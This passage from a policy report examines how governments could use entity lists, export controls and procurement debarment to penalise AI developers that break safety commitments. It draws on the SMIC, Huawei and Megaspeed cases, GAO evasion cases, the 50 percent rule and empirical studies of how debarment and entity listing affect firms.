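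Wassenaar members, including Russia, can change its control lists only by consensus, so smaller groups have agreed on controls without Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up a common list of 50 types of product, including chips and other electronics, that Russia needed for its weapons. Taiwan aligned its controls on goods for Russia and Belarus with American and European ones, according to Global Sanctions. Governments can agree on such lists without accusing a particular company, and each keeps control of its own licences. But a common list of AI chips would not by itself exclude any developer, because the governments would still have to agree on which customers to refuse.

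Allied countries can coordinate their entity lists through parallel listing, in which diplomats agree on a target and each government then acts under its own law. The United States, Britain and the EU have restricted many of the same Russian defence companies in this way. Parallel listing requires no treaty and lets each country meet its own legal standards. It can also be very slow. Taiwan, for example, listed Huawei six years after the United States did. It can leave gaps too, since a company on one country's list may be missing from another's.

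The United States can avoid some of this delay by applying the foreign direct product rule to its allies' companies. A version of the rule introduced in December 2024 restricts shipments of foreign-made chipmaking equipment to certain listed companies, but largely exempts equipment makers in Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. For some machines exported from other partners, such as South Korea, the US requirement applies only if the exporting country has no equivalent control. An ally can thus regain authority over its exporters by adopting rules similar to the US ones.

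This method works because chipmakers everywhere depend on American technology. A coalition could use the same dependence to exclude a frontier developer, but only if the United States joined willingly. If the developer were American, the US government would have to agree to cut off the company's foreign supplies, and it would need to use a power other than the Entity List.

The United States sometimes also lists companies in allied countries. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) covered 140 names, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The ones in Japan were Chinese-owned, according to *米国が一段と強化した対中半導体関連規制（第3弾）を発表（24.12.31施行）* (2025), a summary of the new rules by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre.

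### SMIC in four countries

The Netherlands acted against SMIC before the United States listed it, by withholding an export licence. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and SMIC had reportedly ordered one in 2018. After American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship such a machine to China when it expired in 2019. The United States also claimed authority over ASML's advanced machines because they contain many American components, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Semiconductor Key Companies Added to US Export Control List*.

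The United States listed SMIC on 18 December 2020, along with 60 other entities, according to Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020). The US Department of Commerce cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and organisations in China's military industry. More than four years later, the allies had still not listed the company themselves. In February 2025, OpenSanctions' *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation*, an entry in a database of public blacklists, showed it only on American lists.

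In the meantime, Japan and the Netherlands restricted the machines that SMIC needed. The United States had tightened its own controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and then pressed both countries to do the same. On 23 July 2023, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment (Hamamoto, 2026, *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*). The rule applies to every destination and names neither SMIC nor China. Exporters can use a simplified bulk licence for 42 countries and regions, but exports to China and roughly 160 others need a separate licence in each case. Japan refuses a licence where it fears military use.

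The Dutch government introduced a similar requirement on 1 September 2023 for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had been controlling under its own rules, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government instead of the US government for export licences for those models.

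The United States tightened its restrictions again in December 2024, when it included SMIC among the 16 listed companies covered by its new rule on foreign-made equipment. Taiwan listed SMIC in June 2025, but this changed little for Taiwanese suppliers, which had already pulled back, according to TrendForce. In September 2025 the US listed two more Chinese companies for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC (The Express Tribune, *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East*, 2025). SMIC was apparently still getting some American machines through other companies nearly five years after the US first listed it.

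The four governments reached a similar result, but it took them about six years, and Japan and the Netherlands did it without naming the company. Controls like theirs may slow a whole country's chip industry, but they would be a poor way to enforce a developer's safety commitments, because a penalty for breaking a commitment has to name the firm that broke it and end when the firm remedies the breach. Japan's rule treats careful and careless Chinese chipmakers alike, and neither can get the restrictions lifted by behaving better.

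### Attempts at a common list

From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies had a much tighter system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries, and any member could veto another's request to make an exception for a sensitive item. But COCOM targeted countries rather than individual companies, and it lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 without the veto.

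In 2022 the export-control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime of close allies that could control technology for a wider range of reasons than Wassenaar allows. Governments have instead coordinated more loosely. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology, and waived many licence requirements for countries that adopted equivalent controls. Japan added quantum and advanced chip items to its own controls in May 2025. Willing countries now have something like a shared list of goods, but no body that can list a company for all of them. A joint listing would require each government to accept another's intelligence about a company, often without seeing it, and to give up a decision that affects its own exporters.

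Entity lists also lack the shared set of offences and minimum procedures that the development banks' agreement depends on, as the two best-documented national lists show.

| | Cross-Debarment Agreement | US Entity List | Japan's End User List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion | Activity against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Unresolved concern about involvement in weapons development |
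| Evidence | Misconduct more probable than not, after the firm has had a chance to respond | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts; no hearing before listing | METI's own analysis; no published standard |
| Automatic recognition | Yes, by the four other banks, subject to set conditions and an opt-out | None, but US rules bind some foreign suppliers directly | None |
| Duration | A stated term of more than one year, often a minimum | No fixed term; yearly review | No fixed term; periodic review |
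| Release | The first bank decides, usually once the firm has met set conditions, and the others follow | Unanimous committee vote; other countries need not follow | METI decides when its concern has eased; other countries need not follow |

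## How do firms evade exclusion through subsidiaries?

Development banks and export-control agencies exclude companies by name, so an excluded firm may be able to continue operating under another name. It can trade through a subsidiary, a new company or a buyer acting as a front. It can also work behind an eligible contractor or buy what it needs through a reseller.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has documented several of these methods. Its report *Excluded Parties List System* (2009) describes 25 cases in which federal money went to suppliers that an agency had suspended or debarred. GAO investigators compared identification numbers and addresses in the government's exclusion database with those in its contract records for fiscal 2006 and 2007, then selected serious cases, so the results don't show how common the problem was.

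Many of these suppliers did not need to hide their identity to win contracts. The Department of Agriculture awarded $120,000 to a suspended computer company because an official left out a comma when searching for its name. The agency that ran the database had listed a debarred chemical company under the address of the company's lawyer. The same agency later bought from the company, thinking it was a different firm because the addresses did not match. Better records would have prevented both mistakes, but other suppliers had disguised who they were.

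### Ways round an exclusion

The simplest way to evade exclusion is to use an unlisted subsidiary, because one may already exist when the government acts. The United States put Inspur Group, a Chinese technology conglomerate, on the Entity List in March 2023. Kharon, a company that sells data for screening customers, found tender documents showing that an Inspur subsidiary called Haucore was still receiving Western chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2024. The equipment included a vacuum deposition machine from California, a lithography machine from Germany and etching technology from Britain. These sales may well have been legal, because a parent's listing did not extend to separately incorporated subsidiaries at the time.

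A debarred owner can also keep selling through another company. In October 2005 the US Navy debarred an electronics supplier and its chief executive, who had stolen Navy officials' payment card details and used them for fraudulent purchases. He went on selling to the Defense Logistics Agency through a second company, which had a slightly different name and new identification numbers, and received another $30,000. GAO found that the two companies shared an address, a phone number and a bank account. Most of the second company's sales came after the debarment, but it dated from 2002, so a rule aimed only at companies founded after a debarment would have missed it.

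A sale is harder to challenge because the company really changes hands. In April 2003 the Department of Health and Human Services debarred the owner of a medical equipment company for five years for defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It did not debar the company, so he transferred it to his wife. When the department objected, the couple sold it to a neighbour, who ran into financial trouble two years later and gave it back to the wife. She returned to her maiden name, moved the assets into another company she owned and kept receiving Medicare payments until the debarment ended, after which her husband went back to running the business.

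A debarred owner can secretly keep control of a company. The owner of an aircraft adhesives company persuaded the government to keep buying from it by promising to stay out of daily operations, but he ran it through an intermediary. The intermediary sent him company paperwork at anonymous email addresses and drove miles from the office every lunchtime to brief him on a prepaid phone. The company received $700,000 after the owner made his promise.

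An excluded firm can do some of the work as a subcontractor while an eligible firm signs the contract. GAO did not examine subcontracts, and outsiders can rarely check them because public records usually name only the main contractor. US procurement rules have long barred contractors from giving debarred firms large subcontracts without a compelling reason, except for off-the-shelf products. A contractor's standard subscription to an AI model might fall within that exception.

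A reseller buys goods that it is allowed to have and passes them to a customer that is barred from having them. The two Chinese companies that the United States listed in 2025 for acquiring chipmaking equipment for SMIC are one example. A much larger case, still unproven, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US authorities are investigating whether it sent customers in China some of the Nvidia chips it bought for data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

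In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but made no finding that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, had stopped selling to it in June 2025, 17 months before the listing, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

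### How development banks reach affiliates and successors

The development banks use a test of control. Under principles they agreed in 2012, one company controls another if it can direct the other's management or policies through shares, a contract or other means. The bank must establish this link. Who must prove the other points depends on where the affiliate sits in the corporate group.

A debarment normally extends to every company that the debarred firm controls. To get a subsidiary exempted, the firm must show that the subsidiary was not responsible for the misconduct and that debarring it would be disproportionate and is not needed to prevent evasion. To debar a parent or sister company, the bank must show that the company shared responsibility, for example because a parent knew about the bribes or failed to supervise the subsidiary. Successors normally inherit the debarment, so a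 firm cannot escape it by merging with a clean company.

It makes sense to put the burden for subsidiaries on the firm, because it has the share registers and contracts and the bank would have to search for them. The approach can also reach many companies at once, as when SNC-Lavalin's debarment covered 197 entities.

A World Bank debarment also applies to companies that the debarred firm controls, even if the public list does not name them. Officials in a borrowing country could easily miss an unlisted company, so bidders must declare on the bank's standard bid form that neither they nor their subcontractors are debarred or controlled by anyone who is. A false declaration is itself fraud, so the bank can debar the bidder even if it discovers the evasion only after the contract is awarded.

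In the US, by contrast, a federal debarment covers all of a company's divisions but covers affiliates only if the agency names them. GAO lists the usual signs of affiliation, including shared managers, premises or equipment, family ties, and a new business with the same owners and employees as an excluded one. The electronics supplier's second company showed several of these signs, but the Navy would have had to find and name it to exclude it.

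### From "legally distinct" to 50 percent

Traditionally, a listing on the Entity List covered a company's branches in the same country, even those trading under another name, because a branch is legally part of the company. It did not cover a "legally distinct" (separately incorporated) subsidiary unless BIS listed that subsidiary too. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could respond by creating new firms. BIS then had to find each one and publish another rule to list it, by which time the company might have created more.

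On 29 September 2025, BIS replaced this test with the Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50 percent rule. A foreign company now came under Entity List restrictions automatically if listed companies owned at least half of it, directly or through other companies. Some examples show how the arithmetic works:

- **A chain.** Listed company A owns 60% of B, so the rule covers B. B owns 50% of C. Because B is now restricted, its whole stake counts and the rule covers C as well.
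- **Several owners.** One listed company owns 30% of D and another owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so the rule covers D. If the two owners face different restrictions, D gets the stricter set.
- **A large minority stake.** A listed company owns 49% of E and no other listed company has a share. The rule does not cover E.

Kharon explains that the calculation starts afresh at each level of a chain. The rule therefore covers C, although A's indirect share of it is only 30% (60% of 50%), but leaves out E, where the listed owner has 49%. A listed company could free a subsidiary from the automatic restrictions by selling enough shares to bring its stake below 50%. BIS tried to limit this by treating a large minority stake as a red flag that obliges the supplier to investigate further. The committee that runs the list can also add E by name.

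The rule made suppliers responsible for tracing ownership. A supplier that shipped to a covered company without a licence could be liable even if it did not know who owned the company. If it knew a listed company held a stake but could not determine the stake's size, it generally had to apply for a licence. BIS acknowledged that checking a customer's name against the government's screening list would no longer be enough. It expected only a few hundred extra licence applications a year, though that figure excludes sales that suppliers would abandon to avoid the trouble.

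The rule has two large gaps. It covers companies based on ownership, not control, so it would not reach a company that a listed firm runs under a contract. It also extends only from owner to subsidiary. If a government lists a company but not its shareholders, those shareholders can set up a second company that the rule does not cover. To stop this, a government would have to exclude the owners as well, as the Navy did with the electronics supplier's chief executive.

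The rule was in force for only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The suspension was part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Days before it was due to end, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

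In the meantime the "legally distinct" test applies again, as the law firm Blank Rome notes. That is why BIS had to name the Megaspeed companies one by one, including some with unrelated names, such as Swiftdata and Speedmatrix. Suppliers still cannot knowingly use a subsidiary as a front, and BIS warns in its guidance that selling to a company acting as a front or shell for a listed one would probably break the law. But a prosecutor has to show what the subsidiary was doing, which is much harder than showing who owned it.

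### What an excluded AI developer could do

Suppose a group of governments debars Larch, the invented developer that skipped its promised tests, and cuts off its supply of chips. Larch could not reopen under a new name as easily as a small electronics supplier could. Few companies can train a frontier model, so a new one with Larch's staff, chips and customers would be easy to notice.

Larch might do better by moving its model into a new company, Alder, keeping 49% of the shares and selling the rest to friendly investors. The 50 percent rule would not cover Alder, but the development banks' test would if Larch still chose Alder's managers. The difference matters because some frontier developers already separate ownership from control. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation took about 26% of the company but kept the power to appoint the company's board. A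 coalition that copied the 50 percent rule could exclude the foundation without affecting the company it controls.

Other routes involve no ownership link at all, so governments would need different checks.

| Route | Would a 50 percent rule close it? | What governments would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted subsidiary | Yes, if the developer owns at least half | Control, where the stake is smaller |
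| New company with the same owners | Only if the exclusion also names the owners | Shared managers, premises and bank accounts |
| Sale or spin-off | No, once the developer's stake falls below half | Who appoints the managers and who holds the model weights |
| Subcontract or cloud reseller | No | Which model a product runs on |
| Chip reseller | No | Where the chips are |
| Rented computing | Only where the customer is a subsidiary | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses |
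| Downloadable weights | No | Which models public bodies and contractors run |
| Company founded by former staff | No | Who leads it and whose weights and code it uses |

### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent computing time on another company's chips. For years, US export controls allowed this even for customers in countries to which chip exports required a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that the data centre could not have sent to China without a licence.

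A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by regulating chip shipments rather than the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore counts as Chinese, however many holding companies lie in between.

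The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so a large training run would far exceed it.

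A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. The rule counts data centres together only if they are networked to share work as a single system. Splitting the work between separate data centres would hamper training, which needs fast connections between chips. It would hamper running a finished model much less, because each data centre can answer users' requests with its own copy.

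The rule also covers data centres that change their use after buying the chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre therefore has a strong reason to comply if it wants more American chips, but less reason if it already has all it needs.

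Morrison Foerster notes that the rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based buyers. The requirement should hinder resellers, but it also burdens honest buyers in those countries.

The rule would be little use for enforcing safety commitments because, like Japan's equipment controls, it does not depend on how a developer behaves. Governments could keep most of its design and replace the list of countries with a list of excluded developers. Cloud companies would then have to do most of the checking, because a chip supplier usually cannot see who rents the chips. The cloud companies would need to find out who owns each large customer and who is paying, and watch for several accounts working on the same training run.

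Checks on chip resellers have to rely more on physical inspection. When a news agency's reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in November 2026, they found it locked, with no staff in sight. The registered address of its listed Thai company was a two-desk office in a coworking space. Neither visit showed where the company's chips were. Inspectors would have to count the chips in the data centres, match their serial numbers to sales records, and return later to check that nobody had moved them.

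### Resold models, downloaded weights and departing staff

A developer barred from public contracts could still sell to public bodies through other companies. Cloud providers sell access to many developers' models, and software companies build those models into their own products. A ministry that cancelled its contract with Larch might keep using Larch's model in another supplier's translation tool, and Larch would still be paid.

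To prevent this, the exclusion would have to cover the model as well as the company. Governments could adapt the World Bank's bid form to make suppliers declare which models their products use. Suppliers would need to update the declaration regularly, because a software company can switch models without any visible change to its product. Auditors could check the declaration against the supplier's bills from cloud and AI companies.

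Downloadable weights are harder to deal with. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai release models that anyone can copy and run, and no government can recall every copy once thousands of people have one. The European Commission could order a developer to stop offering the files, but copies would remain on private computers and on servers outside the EU. Export controls offer little help. The US introduced an export category for AI model weights in January 2025, but BIS said that May that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule also deleted it.

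How much free copies of a model weaken an exclusion depends on its purpose. If governments want to penalise the developer, free copies may do little to weaken it, since the developer earns nothing directly from them and can still lose sales of its paid services and its supply of chips. If governments want to protect the public from a dangerous model, excluding the developer after release comes too late, though they could still forbid their own agencies and contractors to run the model. An exact copy is easy to identify by its digital fingerprint, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so a modified copy under a new name could pass unnoticed.

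Staff who leave a firm can also take with them the knowledge needed to build a frontier model. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and turned it into a leading competitor within a few years. They were not evading exclusion, but their move shows that a team can rebuild much of what it had without taking its old employer's shares or name. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company, so a rule that tracks only ownership would have missed the transfer.

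Governments could debar the executives responsible for a breach, as development banks debar individuals, and exclude any company they control. GAO's medical equipment case shows why the order should name both the person and the company. But excluding every firm that hired Larch's engineers would punish people who had no say in the decision to skip the tests, including any who resigned over it. It would also discourage employees from leaving an unsafe developer. It would be fairer to exclude a new company only if it has the same leaders or uses Larch's weights, code or unreleased research. Investigators would need access to the company's systems to check. The weights might be the easiest to trace, because copying a model doesn't leave the long record of computing use that training one from scratch does.

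## Do debarment and entity listing work?

Governments and development banks exclude firms for several reasons, so an exclusion can succeed by one standard and fail by another. It may harm the firm by depriving it of revenue, staff or technology. It may improve conduct, either because the firm reforms or because other firms behave better to avoid exclusion. It may also protect the buyer, whose money no longer goes to a dishonest or careless supplier.

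Official aims vary too. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo (2021) point out in *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* that, under US procurement rules, agencies debar firms to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". The World Bank also wants to deter others. Moiseienko notes in *Corruption Sanctions* that governments can use financial and travel sanctions to condemn corruption or support another country's investigators.

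If several governments debarred Larch, a hypothetical developer, for skipping its tests, they would mainly want Larch to run the tests next time and its competitors not to skip theirs. Yet most of the evidence on debarment and entity listing concerns harm to the excluded firm. The prospect of such harm is necessary for deterrence but doesn't guarantee it.

### What debarment did to firms in Brazil

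The most detailed evidence of harm comes from Brazil. An anti-corruption law that took effect there in January 2014 required every public body to enter its debarments in one public register. In *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, Szerman (2022) linked the register to government records of everyone in formal employment.

Szerman began with 6,862 business establishments that public bodies had debarred between 2014 and 2016. An establishment is a single site, but most of the firms had only one. She kept those that had employees in each of the three years before debarment, and paired 3,179 of them with establishments that had not been debarred. The two establishments in each pair were in the same state and industry, and were similar in staff numbers, pay, record of bidding for federal contracts and size of town.

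The match was imperfect, since the debarred establishments averaged 164 employees and the others averaged 114. But employment in the two groups had followed the same trend before debarment, so the debarment or the scandal behind it probably caused the gap that opened afterwards.

Over the year of debarment and the two years after it, employment at the debarred establishments fell by an average of 47.7% relative to the comparison group. The loss grew from about 31% in the first year to 58% in the third. Debarred establishments also became 15.1 percentage points more likely to leave the formal sector, meaning they had no registered employees left. Some may have reopened under a new tax number, which would look like a closure in the records. Among establishments that kept at least one employee throughout, employment fell by about 16.5%, so closures account for much of the average decline.

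Szerman also followed 81,333 people who had worked at the debarred establishments for at least three years, and compared each with a similar worker elsewhere. Their earnings from formal jobs fell by about 22%. People who still had formal jobs showed no clear loss of pay, so the fall came from people who were out of formal work. Managers, long-serving staff and the highest paid lost the most. The records do not cover informal work, which employed about 40% of Brazilian workers in 2017, so some of the people who appear to have no earnings had probably found informal jobs.

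The 22% figure also needs care because the average loss in money may be well below that, although Szerman reports that the result holds under other definitions of earnings. Debarment lowered a worker's chance of having a formal job by only 3.4 percentage points, which by itself would cut average earnings by a few percent. The estimate is much larger because Szerman measured earnings on a logarithmic scale and gave people without a formal job a value of zero. The average worker started at about 7.3 on that scale, and 3.4% of 7.3 is about 0.25, almost exactly the fall of 0.247 that she estimated and that converts to 22%.

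Lost public contracts seem to explain most of the harm. After debarment, an establishment's chance of winning a federal contract fell by 6.1 percentage points, and the harm was slightly greater where federal contracts had covered more of the payroll. Fines can't explain the harm, because few of the firms had to pay one. To test whether a bad reputation caused it, Szerman looked at people who had left a firm before its debarment. They too earned about 12% less after the debarment, but the estimate is imprecise, and she concludes that reputation played a secondary role.

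Debarments longer than the median of 12 months did substantially more damage, perhaps because the firms lost more contracts or had done something worse. Either way, the results probably overstate what the same penalty would do to a frontier developer. About half of the Brazilian establishments had won federal contracts, and many were builders or traders, whereas the largest AI companies sell mainly to private customers.

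### What listing did to Chinese firms

An entity listing seems to shrink a firm, even though it restricts the firm's supplies rather than its sales. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found financial records for 149 Chinese firms on the US Entity List and compared these firms with unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries from 2012 to 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

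After listing, the firms' revenue fell by 58% on average relative to the comparison group, their total assets by 36% and their employment by 33%. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms the US listed before 2020. The economists found no significant effect on profit or the solvency ratio, which measures a firm's ability to meet its debts. They conclude that listing makes firms smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

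The economists had reason to expect that second result. The list included 1,227 Chinese names, but they could use only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. This excluded any firm that collapsed sooner, so the sample provides little evidence about survival. The study could also overstate losses. If a listed firm moved some of its business to a new company, as many can, its recorded revenue would fall even though its owners had lost nothing.

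A listing need not reduce sales directly, so the size of the fall is surprising. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firms' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw the firms as a risk, or that the firms could not make enough to fill their orders. Their data cannot show which is right. The firms spent cash first and kept staff and factories for longer than their falling sales justified, as one would expect if managers thought the trouble was temporary.

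Researchers disagree about whether listing also holds back innovation. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones with similar patenting histories. Listed firms then filed 9.9% fewer patent applications, or 14.0% fewer after an adjustment for quality, measured by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States, and by some measures the other listed firms filed more.

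Listed firms also worked less with American inventors after listing, and more with inventors in advanced Asian economies. The firms with the most valuable patents in their industry had a smaller decline. American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors also filed fewer patents in technologies where the US had listed a firm.

By contrast, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that entity listing raised patent applications and research spending. They studied companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Albertson and colleagues cite four more studies with similar results. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending between 2015 and 2022.

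Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the samples. Companies on a stock exchange can raise money for research more easily than the wider group of firms that Cao and colleagues studied. Patents are also an ambiguous measure of success. A firm that loses an American supplier may have to spend heavily to reinvent a part it used to buy. The resulting patents would be evidence of short-term harm, but they could make the next restriction less effective in the long run.

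### What listing cost American suppliers

The country that imposes the restriction bears some of the cost. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The companies stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries.

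The affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* quotes an average loss of $857 million per supplier, which implies about 150 suppliers. These losses fell on shareholders and reflect expected future sales, not revenue the companies had already lost. The suppliers also formed fewer relationships with other Chinese customers because they feared their products would end up with a restricted firm. The Chinese firms replaced the lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones.

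A reply in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that American companies lose sales because of export controls. But it argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, so controls must also block supplies from other countries. Otherwise a foreign competitor takes the business and the Chinese customer still gets the product. The argument is about national advantage, but it applies equally to a scheme for enforcing safety commitments, because a chipmaker would have little reason to support an exclusion that handed its customer to a competitor.

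### Huawei and the Chinese AI laboratories

Huawei's case suggests that the effect of an entity listing depends heavily on suppliers in other countries. The United States put the company and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in 2019. Cao and colleagues recount that Google could no longer provide its services for new Huawei phones, and that Huawei developed its own operating system. Yet Huawei's reported revenue kept rising until 2021.

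| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | |
| 2019 | 859 | US puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2020 | 891 | US extends its controls to foreign-made chips; TSMC stops deliveries |
| 2021 | 637 | |
| 2022 | 642 | |
| 2023 | 704 | Huawei sells a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC |
| 2024 | 862 | |

Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, after TSMC in Taiwan had stopped supplying it, rather than soon after the original listing in 2019. This fits the view that exclusion hurts much more when foreign suppliers take part, but the timing could also have other causes. Huawei had stockpiled chips, which would have delayed the effect of the 2019 listing. It also lost the revenue from Honor, its cheaper phone brand, when it sold the brand in November 2020, although it sold Honor because the controls had cut off the brand's supplies.

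By 2024 Huawei's revenue was almost back to its peak. SMIC could make phone chips for it that were some years behind TSMC's best, and Huawei was selling its own Ascend AI chips to Chinese customers that could not buy Nvidia's. The restrictions did serious damage for several years, but they also gave Huawei and SMIC a reason to build a supply chain that the United States does not control.

The effect on Chinese AI laboratories is harder to establish. Albertson and colleagues' data end in 2024, so they cannot cover laboratories that the US listed in 2025, such as Z.ai, which went on the Entity List that January. Z.ai continued to release models, and a year after the listing it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. The listing clearly did not stop Z.ai, but nobody can observe how it would have done otherwise.

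Chip controls affect all Chinese laboratories, listed or not. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier version of the US rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said earlier that year that the company's main problem was a shortage of advanced chips rather than money. Chinese laboratories could also rent chips abroad, a gap that the US has only recently begun to close. Chinese companies still release some of the best downloadable models, though they trail the leading American developers. The controls have probably slowed the Chinese companies, but estimating by how much would require separating the effect of the chip shortage from the effects of differences in money, talent and experience.

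### Does exclusion improve conduct?

None of these findings shows that exclusion makes firms behave better. Szerman's study cannot show this because deterrence would mostly appear among firms that have not been debarred, and she used those firms as her comparison group. If every builder in Brazil had paid fewer bribes after 2014 for fear of the register, comparing debarred builders with their matches would not reveal the change. A researcher would need to compare bribery across whole markets where the threat of debarment was stronger or weaker. Szerman had no data on bribery, and she states that she could not estimate the benefits of debarment.

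Because firms hide bribery and collusion, Cerrone and colleagues studied deterrence in a laboratory, in what they describe as the first experiment on debarment and collusion. Participants bid in repeated auctions to supply a buyer, and the lowest bid won. Each auction had two strong bidders, with costs between 20 and 60, and two weak ones, with costs between 80 and 120. The strong bidders could agree to collude, in which case one made the real bid and paid the other to submit a losing one.

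In the economists' model, a strong bidder with a cost of 30 should bid 45 if the strong bidders compete. If they collude, that bidder only has to beat the weak bidders and can ask for 80. If the buyer then debars both strong bidders, leaving only the weak ones, a weak bidder with a cost of 90 would bid 105, even in honest competition. The buyer therefore pays more during the debarment than it did during the collusion, and gains overall only if the threat of debarment prevents enough collusion in other auctions.

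In the experiment, participants colluded less often under the threat of debarment than with no penalty, and their bids moved towards the competitive level. Longer debarments deterred them more. With short debarments, the bidders who remained in the auction raised their prices, apparently without any explicit agreement. Because short debarments deterred less, they happened more often, which gave the remaining bidders more time to learn that they could charge more. The bidder with the lowest cost also won less often. A fine led to much the same behaviour as a short debarment but a more efficient result, since it kept everyone in the market.

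This experiment is the only direct evidence here that the threat of debarment improves conduct, and its setting was artificial. No new firm could enter the auction, and participants were not risking a real business. Frontier AI resembles the experiment in one respect, since only a few companies compete and new ones rarely appear. If the results carry over, a coalition should prefer a fine, or a long exclusion it seldom has to use, to frequent short exclusions. Auriol and Soreide's *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* offers some theoretical support, finding that debarment can deter corruption in markets with little competition if firms value future contracts and run some risk of detection.

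The research on entity listing covers money, patents and trade, but not whether listed firms stopped the conduct that the US government listed them for. American suppliers did stop selling to listed firms, but this shows only that the suppliers obey export law.

Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, although the US had listed it a month earlier. The listing concerned Z.ai's alleged help to China's military, and publishing a framework would not have got the company off the list. The listing therefore gave it no reason to keep its promise, so the missed deadline was not a failure of the listing. The development banks avoid this problem through conditional release, in which they tell a debarred firm what it must do to be reinstated. Even then, a working compliance programme shows that the firm has met the bank's conditions, but not necessarily that its staff have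 stopped paying bribes.

### Does exclusion protect the buyer?

Debarment automatically gives the buyer some protection, because a debarred firm cannot win a contract and then cheat on it. Whether the buyer is better off overall depends on who gets the contract instead. Søreide, Gröning and Wandall (2016) argue in *An Efficient Anticorruption Sanctions Regime?* that the World Bank's sanctions system works against the Bank's own aims for this reason.

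They note that the borrowing government awards the contracts and controls the money, while the Bank punishes only the supplier. Debarring a firm that paid a bribe leaves the official who took it in place to ask another firm for one. With fewer bidders, the winner can charge more, so there is more profit to share and the next bribe may be larger. Debarment could then reduce the number of corrupt deals without reducing the total amount stolen.

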